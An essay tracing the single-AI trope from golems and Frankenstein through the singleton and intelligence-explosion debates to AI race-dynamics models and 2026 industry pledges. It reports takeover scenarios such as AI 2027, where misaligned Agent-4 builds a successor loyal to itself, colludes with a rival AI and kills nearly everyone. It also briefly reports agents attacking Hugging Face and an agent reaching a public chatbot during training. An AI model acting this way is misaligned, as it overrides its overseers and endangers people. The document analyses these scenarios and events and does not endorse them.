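In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life with sacred words. In the best-known version, Rabbi Judah Loew makes one to protect the Jews of Prague and has to stop it when it runs wild. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) also has one maker and one creature. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers in films, traces the mad scientist in his isolated laboratory back past Shelley to medieval portrayals of alchemists.

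The pattern appeared early in film. In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), the inventor Rotwang makes one robot in the likeness of a woman named Maria. *From Mary Shelley to Netflix* (2026) describes him as an archetypal mad scientist who wants the robot to cause chaos.

Shelley keeps her creature alone for a reason that is central to the plot. The creature begs Victor Frankenstein for a companion, and he starts to make one. He tears her apart before she is finished because he fears that the two would have children whose descendants would threaten humanity.

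Religion supplies another model. Goedecke compares the single AI to the Christian God, who has one mind and never argues with himself. "The Last Question" makes the link explicit by ending with its computer repeating God's first words in Genesis. The novelist Charles Stross (2017), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to a hackers' conference in Leipzig, calls transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome human limits through technology, a "warmed-over Christian heresy". He thinks the story of an AI that improves itself until it transforms the world depends on a miracle at several points. Stross is talking about people who expect this to happen, though some of them grew up reading the same novels as everyone else.

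The best numbers on fictional makers come from *Who Makes AI?*, a study by Cave, Dihal and colleagues of how films portray women in AI. They began with 1,413 films, chosen for their revenue or prizes. AI features in 142 of these, and 86 of those show or clearly mention somebody who makes it. These 86 films have 116 makers, of whom 88 are men and seven are women. The rest are robots, aliens, companies and the like. Cave and colleagues classed 38 of the 116 as geniuses, and 14 as prodigies or otherwise precocious from childhood.

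The study does not count how many geniuses work alone. It calls Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man*, a lone genius, and describes Nathan, the inventor in *Ex Machina* (2014), working in a house that visitors can reach only by helicopter. But the totals suggest that teams are rare. If each of the 116 makers belongs to just one film, at least 56 of the 86 films have a single maker.

Other numbers fit the Frankenstein pattern less well. In the remaining 56 of the 142 films, no maker appears. A corporation produced the AI in 32 films, and in ten of those nobody in particular was in charge of it.

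A lone maker can also have many creations. In a blog post about the study, Cave and colleagues describe the male scientists in *Metropolis*, *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and *Ex Machina* as "Frankenstein-esque". But Nathan, the scientist in *Ex Machina*, has built a series of robots, and two of them kill him together. The robot boy in *A.I.* finds rows of boxed copies of himself at his maker's offices. Writers seem to have kept Frankenstein's maker and rebellion more often than his single creature.

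### A stand-in for the corporation

Some writers think the feared machine represents something people already live with. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang starts with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that keeps improving itself until it covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang answers that technology companies already behave this way. The strawberry picker grows exponentially and destroys its competitors until it has a monopoly, as every startup would like to do.

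The machine never considers whether its plan is a good idea, and Chiang says the market doesn't reward executives for doing so either. He also compares the machine, which nobody can switch off, to internet companies, which have faced very little regulation. He concludes that entrepreneurs have mistaken their own excesses for a monster. In a 2021 interview quoted in The New York Times' *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We’re Not Talking About*, he extended the idea, saying that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism.

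Stross made a similar argument in his Leipzig talk the same month, calling corporations "very old, very slow AIs". A corporation joins many people into one legal person and can replace any of them, as a human body replaces cells. Whatever it makes, it must also bring in money, or a bigger company will take it over. Stross compares this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. He calls Musk's own car company a "battery maximizer". In its summary of the talk, Boing Boing (2017) says that technology leaders are projecting fears of their own businesses onto computers.

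The two versions imply different numbers of machines. Chiang's monopolist would explain why there is only one, since it has eliminated the others. Stross's corporations are numerous. They compete and take one another over, and each has several aims at once. A novelist who followed his comparison would write about many AIs, and Stross had already done so in *Accelerando* (2005), where artificial minds descended from automated businesses drive humanity out of the inner solar system.

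The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He accepts that AIs and companies may resemble each other but denies that the resemblance is evidence of whether AI is dangerous. He notes that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes that engineers will never build one. He also distrusts attempts to diagnose hidden motives, because anyone who looks for resemblances will always find some. As a parody, he suggests that Watson and Crick gave DNA two intertwined strands because they worked so closely together. Finally, he argues that the worry about AI began with Bostrom in Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley took it up.

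Several of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was criticizing capitalism and had not tried to prove that AI is safe. They have a point, although Chiang does write that the doomsayers' sincerity is not evidence of a real threat.

Chiang and Stross both discuss what entrepreneurs fear, so applying their argument to films and novels takes a further step. Alexander's complaint about resemblances is most convincing here. Skynet might stand for a corporation, but it might equally stand for the Pentagon or nuclear weapons. Colossus and AM were government projects. Čapek took the word "robot" from the Czech for forced labour, and his robots look more like the workers than the company. A theory that can fit all these stories does not explain why some have one machine and others have millions.

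The film counts provide a partial check. Corporations made the AI in 32 of the 86 films and military organisations in ten, so filmmakers clearly associate AI with business. But a film that already shows a greedy company has little need for a machine to represent one.

### More than one reason at a time

A single story can reflect all of these causes. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the computer fills a mountain, as a film audience of 1970 would have expected. It gains a voice in time for the last act. Forbin remarks that all scientists should have to read *Frankenstein*. The film also shows a defence establishment that has handed its decisions to a system it can't stop. Many viewers during the Cold War may have felt that this was true even without a computer.

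Of the explanations, drama has the best support from the examples. It applies to 1968 as well as to 2023, and it would explain why novels and long series feature many AIs more often than films do. Displacement has the weakest support, because it is hard to say what would count against it.

Counting the AIs in each story across a large sample could better distinguish between the explanations. If hardware matters most, the number should rise from one decade to the next. If drama matters, the number should differ between films and longer works. If belief in one God matters, stories from countries with many gods should have more AIs. The largely Japanese and American collection that Osawa and colleagues assembled would be a reasonable place to start testing this.

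## Did AI safety researchers take the single AI from fiction?

Several of the people who shaped AI safety research read a lot of science fiction, and Vernor Vinge, one of the writers they learned from, won prizes for writing it. They also had a reason, independent of fiction, to expect one AI to end up in control. If AI can improve AI, its abilities may grow so fast that a developer with a small lead soon leaves every rival far behind. Researchers developed this argument over about fifty years, and its earliest versions did not assume there would be only one machine.

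### Turing, Good and Vinge

In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) traces the idea of artificial superintelligence back at least to the statistician I. J. Good and to a warning Alan Turing gave in 1951. Turing thought a machine that could think might think better than people do. He said people would feel humbled as a species even if they could switch such machines off at the right moments.

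In another talk from about the same time, Turing said he expected machines to take control eventually, and he referred his audience to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872). In that novel, a country has destroyed its machines for fear that they would evolve into its masters. Turing did draw on fiction, but both the novel and his talk were about many machines rather than a single one. He imagined the machines talking to one another to sharpen their wits.

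Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people could set a machine to design a better machine. He thought it might lead to utopia or to human extinction. In the more widely quoted *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

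The blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the whole passage, including two sentences that people usually leave out. In them, Good finds it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction makes this point, and he adds, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He openly acknowledges the debt, but the idea he shares with the novelists is that machines could design machines. He doesn't say how many of these machines there would be or what would happen to a rival's machine.

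Researchers also influenced fiction. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and in Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, a 1980s breakthrough by Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky made HAL possible.

Vinge was a novelist and a professor of mathematics. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would emerge, probably between 2005 and 2030. Progress would then become so fast that nobody could say beforehand what would follow. He called that point the Singularity.

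Vinge's paper refers to fiction throughout. Nine of the 30 entries in its source list are stories or novels, including two of his own. He cites Greg Bear's *Blood Music* as a picture of the world changing within hours, and *Dune* for its law against thinking machines. He suggests that science fiction writers felt the Singularity first, because they found they could no longer imagine the near future.

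Later writers mainly took from Vinge the idea that change would be fast, but he did not predict a single AI. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from a computer, from a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, from people closely linked to computers, or from biology. He expected the resulting minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, which would make them hard to count. He also thought a ban would fail, because automation gives such an advantage that banning it would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

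### What Bostrom meant by a singleton

The word "singleton" comes from mathematics, where it means a set with one member. While Nick Bostrom was still working out how to use the term, he told a mailing list for futurists that it "does not imply a unity of mind". Bostrom (1998) explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds, including human ones. He cared more about whether the world could avoid waste on a global scale, such as a race to colonise space that uses up the resources the competitors want.

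In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as having an agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could form without a government or a ruling machine if all sufficiently advanced individuals came to share the same values. Asimov's four Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" would arguably count as a singleton, because they arrive at one policy from one shared rule.

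Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. His main evidence was that people have organised themselves into ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nations and international bodies, a trend he saw as pointing towards a single one. He named AI as one of several technologies that might help, alongside better surveillance and lie detection. He also described a faster route, in which somebody gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) and uses it to stop others from catching up. His source for this route was the engineer Eric Drexler, who later became a prominent critic of the single-AI picture.

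He thought that a singleton could end arms races, but that if it turned bad, there would be no neighbouring state to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

### Yudkowsky's warning

The best-known advocate of the faster route was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. He was also one of the sternest critics of arguing from stories, and on 16 October 2007 he published a blog post against treating films and novels as evidence about AI. According to MinibearRex's (2011) summary for the forum LessWrong, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, he argued that a writer invents and selects events for the sake of the story, so they are not a representative sample of the real world.

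Yudkowsky also objected that a novelist has to choose one version of events, down to what the hero is holding, while a forecaster can give three possible outcomes and a probability for each. Films also shape which questions people discuss. Someone who begins with *The Matrix* will talk about robot armies and who would beat them, and may never ask what other kinds of mind an engineer could build.

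Yudkowsky admitted to a lapse of his own. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, somebody mentioned a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* whose link to a computer had not made him especially powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending someone who did not exist.

*From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a post on a blog hostile to this kind of futurism, reports a reader's view that dismissing science fiction was the futurists' "latest gambit", and it names Yudkowsky. The suspicion is understandable, because people who often hear that their ideas are science fiction have an obvious motive for distancing themselves from the genre.

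Good's remark, Vinge's source list and Yudkowsky's slip are good evidence that these men knew the stories well, but much weaker evidence that the stories made them expect one AI, especially as Butler and Vinge wrote about more than one machine. Fiction may have made them think of a single AI sooner than they otherwise would have, which is the kind of influence Yudkowsky worried about. Whether the conclusion is right is a separate question, which readers can judge by checking the argument for it.

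### From a small lead to control

The argument has four steps.

1. AI becomes good enough at AI research to produce better AI, which then does the research better still.
2. Its abilities grow so fast that other developers cannot catch up or copy it in time.
3. The leader's small lead turns into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
4. The leader uses that advantage to prevent anyone else from building a competitor. If the leader has lost control of its AI, the AI does this instead.

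The argument is weak in explaining how a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose two developers follow the same path, with ability doubling every T months, and one is L months ahead. At any moment the leader has completed L/T more doublings, so its ability is 2^(L/T) times the follower's.

| Time ability takes to double | One-month lead | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
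| Four months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| One month | 2 | 8 | about 4,100 |
| One week | about 20 | about 8,000 | about 4.5 quadrillion |

If ability doubles every four months, a leader with a three-month lead is 1.7 times as able as the follower. That could win it many customers, but it does not sound like enough to conquer the world. If ability doubles every week, the same lead makes it about 8,000 times as able.

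If T stays the same, a leader that is 1.7 times ahead this year will still be 1.7 times ahead in ten years, however much both systems improve. While both developers follow the same path, the ratio between them increases only if growth accelerates.

For example, suppose the leader's first doubling takes four months, the next takes two, the next takes one, and so on, with the follower still three months behind. The leader is 1.7 times as able as the follower after four months, 2.4 times after six and 4 times after seven. About three weeks later it is 12 times as able. On this schedule the leader's ability would become infinite at eight months, so no real project could keep to it, but even a few of these doublings would give the leader a significant advantage.

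A leader can also pull away by growing faster than its rival. If the leader's abilities double every four months and the follower's every five, the ratio between them doubles every twenty months. A developer might gain this advantage by keeping its best AI for its own research or by sabotaging competitors. Theft and imitation by rivals shorten the lead.

For convenience, all of this treats ability as a single quantity that can double, but nobody has a unit for measuring it. A system that is twice as good at programming may not be twice as good at anything needed for conquest, and factories and armies take time to build even for someone who knows exactly how.

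### Hanson's objection

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson attacked this part of the argument in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for a sudden burst of self-improvement.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can enter most industries and dominate them. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later, and the team broke up. The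 tools had not made even their inventors radically more productive.

Hanson argued that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools. He saw no reason why "a small team of AI minds, or even a single mind" would be an exception.

Yudkowsky replied that competitors differ in how quickly they can turn their output into resources for producing more. He thought this explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not. Hanson understood him to mean that an AI could change the basic design of its own mind, while Engelbart's engineers, like all humans, could not change theirs, even with a better tool like the mouse.

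On 30 November 2008 Hanson wrote that he found Yudkowsky's timescale the hardest part to accept. He read Yudkowsky as expecting an AI to go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, with a doubling time of perhaps an hour. He wrote that the key issues came from this timescale being so much shorter than one team's lead over another, or the time others need to react. In the table's terms, T has to be far smaller than L. With an hourly doubling, a one-day lead amounts to a factor of nearly 17 million, so Yudkowsky's conclusion did follow from his assumption. Hanson doubted the assumption because no earlier trend had come close to that speed.

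Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far ahead the winner of a technological race finishes. The winner may be far ahead if a few crucial choices determine quality. Leaks of information and shared standards keep competitors close together, and Hanson thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than some earlier changes in the history of life. The last few years of AI development are consistent with his view, since the lead has changed often and the best downloadable models are only months behind. But this evidence comes from a period of fairly steady growth, and Yudkowsky's scenario begins when such a period ends.

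Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what to aim for. Yudkowsky called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He thought independent powers would waste enormous resources defending themselves, and nobody could stop the cruellest of them from torturing the minds they owned. If AI improved too slowly to take over, he hoped that human minds running on computers would set up a central authority under majority vote. Hanson answered that a plan to have one's AI take over the world sounded like a declaration of total war, and could start a serious conflict even if it had no chance of working.

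Yudkowsky's single power was therefore partly something he hoped for. That hope can be found in "The Evitable Conflict", but hardly in *The Terminator*. He was also less certain about the mechanism than his reputation suggests. His later technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), compares local intelligence explosions with distributed ones and, in one of its last sections, calls the whole subject an open problem.

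### *Superintelligence* and Drexler's alternative

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger audience. In the book, as in the comparison of T with L, the outcome depends on the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, Bostrom expects the first project to finish it before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. He thinks a takeoff of months or years could go either way.

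Bostrom also considers why somebody with a decisive lead might not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. He notes that human leaders have scruples, fear the risks, and depend on organisations whose members may disagree. He thinks an AI might have none of these restraints. Without this claim, the last step of his argument does not follow from the one before.

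The chapter on multipolar scenarios in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is one of the bleakest in the book. Digital workers can be copied as soon as there is hardware for them, so competition pushes wages down to the cost of running a copy, which is far too little for a human to live on. Bostrom compares human workers to horses, whose numbers in America fell from about 26 million to two million within a few decades as tractors and cars replaced them. In the worst case, which he calls "a Disneyland without children", the competing machines have no conscious experience, and the economy produces technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

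He also doubts that such a world would stay multipolar. Another breakthrough could give one power a decisive lead, the rivals could unite by treaty, or large groups of copies with the same goals could outgrow everyone else. So the field's most influential book did discuss a world with many AIs, but mostly as a stage on the way to a singleton or as a disaster in itself. Only one of its fifteen chapters is about that world, and many readers came away picturing one machine.

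Drexler challenged that picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. He accepts that AI will speed up AI research, perhaps enormously, but denies that this requires an AI that rewrites itself. Research consists of many tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code, running tests and comparing results. Developers can automate these one after another with separate systems, each of which does a limited job and stops. AI then improves faster and faster, even though none of these systems has a plan for the world.

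Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". People could buy superhuman ability at almost any task, including creating new services, without anyone building a single superhuman agent. They could also have several different systems check one another's work. Under his proposal, the argument's first step no longer leads to its last, because AI could improve rapidly without producing a system that tries to stay in control.

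Drexler's critics reply that people will build general agents anyway, because a system that acts by itself is more useful than one that waits for instructions. This prediction has held up well. Developers now sell agents that work for hours, and one broadly capable model does many jobs that Drexler expected specialised systems to do. He was closer to right about how the work would be organised. When a company today puts thousands of copies of a model on a research problem, each has a limited task, and people decide what the project is for.

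### A scenario with many copies

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, combines nearly all of these ideas. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. The AI in the scenario runs as many copies rather than as a single machine. In March 2027 OpenBrain uses 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3 as programmers. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking at about fifty times human speed.

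Even that workforce speeds up research only about fifty times, because the copies have to wait for experiments that use scarce chips. That is still roughly a year of progress every week, so DeepCent's delay of about two months equals more than eight years of ordinary research. The forecasters thus take the calculation seriously and supply the missing acceleration, which comes from many copies of one model instead of Good's one machine.

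The copies of Agent-4 have goals that their developer did not intend, and the scenario then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor negotiates with DeepCent's AI, and they produce a joint system, Consensus-1, which both governments accept because they believe it will enforce a peace treaty. A few years later, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and switches to models that people can oversee, and a small committee of Americans ends up with extraordinary power.

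*AI 2027* describes two rival powers and hundreds of thousands of AI copies, but both of its endings lead to something close to a singleton. As in *Colossus*, two systems built to oppose each other secretly join forces. *AI 2027* gives a better reason for this than most novels do, since each AI gains more from a bargain than from a war. This explanation still depends on the copies of Agent-4 behaving as one party with one aim.

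Yudkowsky's warning also applies to this scenario. It is a story, and the blogger Scott Alexander, one of its authors, rewrote it to make it more readable. Each vivid detail makes the whole sequence less probable but easier to believe. The second ending helps by reminding readers that the scenario describes possibilities. The background research published with the scenario gives estimates as probabilities, the form Yudkowsky asked for.

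### Does AI speed up its own development?

Whether growth accelerates depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability doubles the research it can do. If the next doubling then takes more than twice as much research, progress slows. If it takes exactly twice as much, progress stays steady, and if it takes less, progress accelerates.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured something similar for computer chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This does not rule out an explosion. Density doubled about twenty times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers,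 progress would have accelerated sharply.

That calculation makes an explosion look more likely than it should, because it counts only people. Chip researchers also need laboratories and factories, and AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. If the number of researchers doubles and the number of chips does not, many of the new researchers will have to wait to run their experiments.

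Developers now say that AI does a good part of their research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude leads about a quarter of the work. Although this is a company's account of its own product, the figure would have seemed remarkable to either side in 2008.

A quarter of the work is still far from a runaway. If AI did that quarter instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would take three-quarters of the original time, which makes it a third faster. For a project to go ten times faster, AI would have to take over nine-tenths of the work, including the slowest parts. The real speedup could be larger than a third, since AI presumably helps with the remaining work too, or smaller, because a job that Claude leads still takes time and people still check it.

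Training is one of the slowest parts of improving an AI. A large training run takes weeks or months, so improvements that require a new model can't have a doubling time of one week. Developers can change the software around an existing model much faster, in hours or days, but nobody has shown how much such changes can achieve without a better model.

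## What did the single AI leave out about rival developers?

In the *Terminator* films, Skynet's makers have no competitor, so nobody skips a safety test for fear that another company will finish first. The danger therefore comes entirely from the machine and the decision to trust it. Real developers face "race dynamics", the pressure to cut safety work to keep up with competitors. This pressure can make AI more dangerous even if everyone involved is competent and would prefer to be careful.

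A few of the stories come close to this. In *Person of Interest*, the AI with fewer restrictions gets ahead of its rival. *Colossus* grows out of an arms race, but the film begins after Colossus has been built, and both machines do roughly what their designers intended. The trouble comes from what the governments asked for, not from a check someone skipped to save time.

### A race in which caution costs speed

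Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe such a race with a small mathematical model. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

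If the winner has chosen safety level s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never finish, so their precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the largest risk of disaster a team would take to beat a rival whose AI is certain to be safe. At an enmity of 0.2, a team would accept up to a 20 per cent chance of disaster to win.

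A lone team would have no reason to give up any safety because it would have no rival to beat, so the model would predict no disaster. A story with one developer needs some other mistake to start the plot.

### Two teams, then five

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, which is 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other, and enmity is at its maximum, 1. The stronger team can choose a safety level of 0.3, which lowers its score to 0.6. The weaker team could match that score only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain if it won, so it has no reason to try. The stronger team wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the weaker team's skill had been 0.8, the stronger team would have had to lower its safety level to 0.1, and the risk would have been 90 per cent.

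In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in skill divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader is reckless when a rival is close but can be completely safe when it is far enough ahead. Today's leaders are rarely far ahead, as the frequent changes at the top of Epoch AI's index suggest.

When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s times e. But the cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in n when there are n teams. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en). With more teams, each is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less to lose by being careless.

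The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to the team sizes and enmities they plotted. It sets µ to 1, which means the largest possible skill gap between teams gives the same lead as dropping all precautions.

| Average risk of disaster | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
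| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team knows every skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams increase it, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and it is unlikely that all five are weak.

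Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge in their model. With two moderately hostile teams, the risk rises from zero to about half when each team learns its own capability.

These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody can measure µ for a real AI race, and a real developer can add some kinds of safety without losing much time. The model also covers only teams that choose once and disasters caused by the winner.

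In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This was an exploratory finding from a game, but a company in second place might reason the same way.

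### Belief in one winner makes a race worse

Researchers who expected a singleton had thought about rivalry between developers, and many of them expected the race to have one winner. Bostrom helped write the race model a year before *Superintelligence* came out. The model shares the singleton theorists' central assumption that whoever builds the first AI takes the whole prize.

If developers expect the first powerful AI to decide everyone's future, losing to a rival seems nearly as bad to them as a disaster, and enmity approaches 1. *counter considerations on ai arms races*, an essay on the proposal that the United States should build such an AI as a national project, argues that the promise of a decisive strategic advantage itself fuels the arms race.

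*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists further harms. When every side places enormous value on being first, the world has less time to work out how to control AI, and money and staff move away from safety research. The United States and China find it harder to cooperate, and secrecy makes public debate harder. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the terms of the 2013 model, an enmity of just 0.1 would be enough for that, which means a strong preference for one's own side rather than hatred.

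### Whether rivals can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take up this exchange and ask why coordination is so difficult.

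They point out that the 2013 model is static, so no developer in it can react to a rival. In their own model, two firms keep developing until each decides to stop for good. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely the further the leading firm goes. When this risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop, provided the other does too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, and disaster eventually becomes certain.

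Two firms that would both be willing to stop will still race until disaster if each thinks the other may be the kind that never stops. Faster monitoring does not always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

In the later paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms race if the danger is low, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when rivals can see a firm's unreleased AI only after a delay, because the firm can build a bigger lead in secret.

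This is compatible with the 2013 finding that ignorance is safer, because the models deal with different situations. In the 2013 model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are but cannot respond to what those rivals do later. In the newer models, firms can watch each other's conduct and adjust. An inspector who confirms that a rival has slowed down would therefore help, while a public ranking that shows two companies nearly tied could make things worse if they have no agreement to protect.

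The firms in both papers care only about their own profits. Even when they know what their rivals are doing, they may accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan calculates that the best rule common to all three companies would stretch this period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent.

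He attributes about two-thirds of the difference in risk to competition for commercial leadership. The rest comes from each company bearing only part of the danger its speed creates. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so most of the benefit is lost.

In this model, a common rule that made the period last 69 months would nearly halt work on making AI more capable. Gan's formula for the length of the period implies that each company would have to devote less than a tenth of one per cent of its computing power to that work, compared with half in the race. Gan describes his numbers as illustrative, and the 75 per cent is an assumption he borrowed. His conclusion about acting alone also depends on how the prize is divided, but it fits what the companies have said about why they hesitate.

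### What the companies did in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress in AI capabilities, because AI was starting to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, since models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

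Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed only to the evaluators, who can verify a slowdown but do not cause one. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He asked for restraint on the condition that others shared it, as the models would predict of a company in a race.

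Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the call and promised to admit evaluators as well. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed it, but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed. Fudenberg and Koh also mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

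OpenAI went further that month and paused training and testing of its most capable models so it could work on safety and security. In Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. The pause was real restraint, but OpenAI also had security problems to fix. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, connects the pause with a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

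On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed. He argues that it will not slow the race, because a company still gains as much as before by going faster. In his model, however, requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the risk from 75 to about 54 per cent.

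Relations with China show the same mixture. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei (2026) welcomed the move in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline can stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not require either country to slow development. Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto Romero quotes the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. He also quotes President Trump's reason for refusing a slowdown, which assumes a single winner: "whoever wins AI wins."

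Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Six weeks is substantial in this industry because a leading model typically keeps its lead for only slightly longer.

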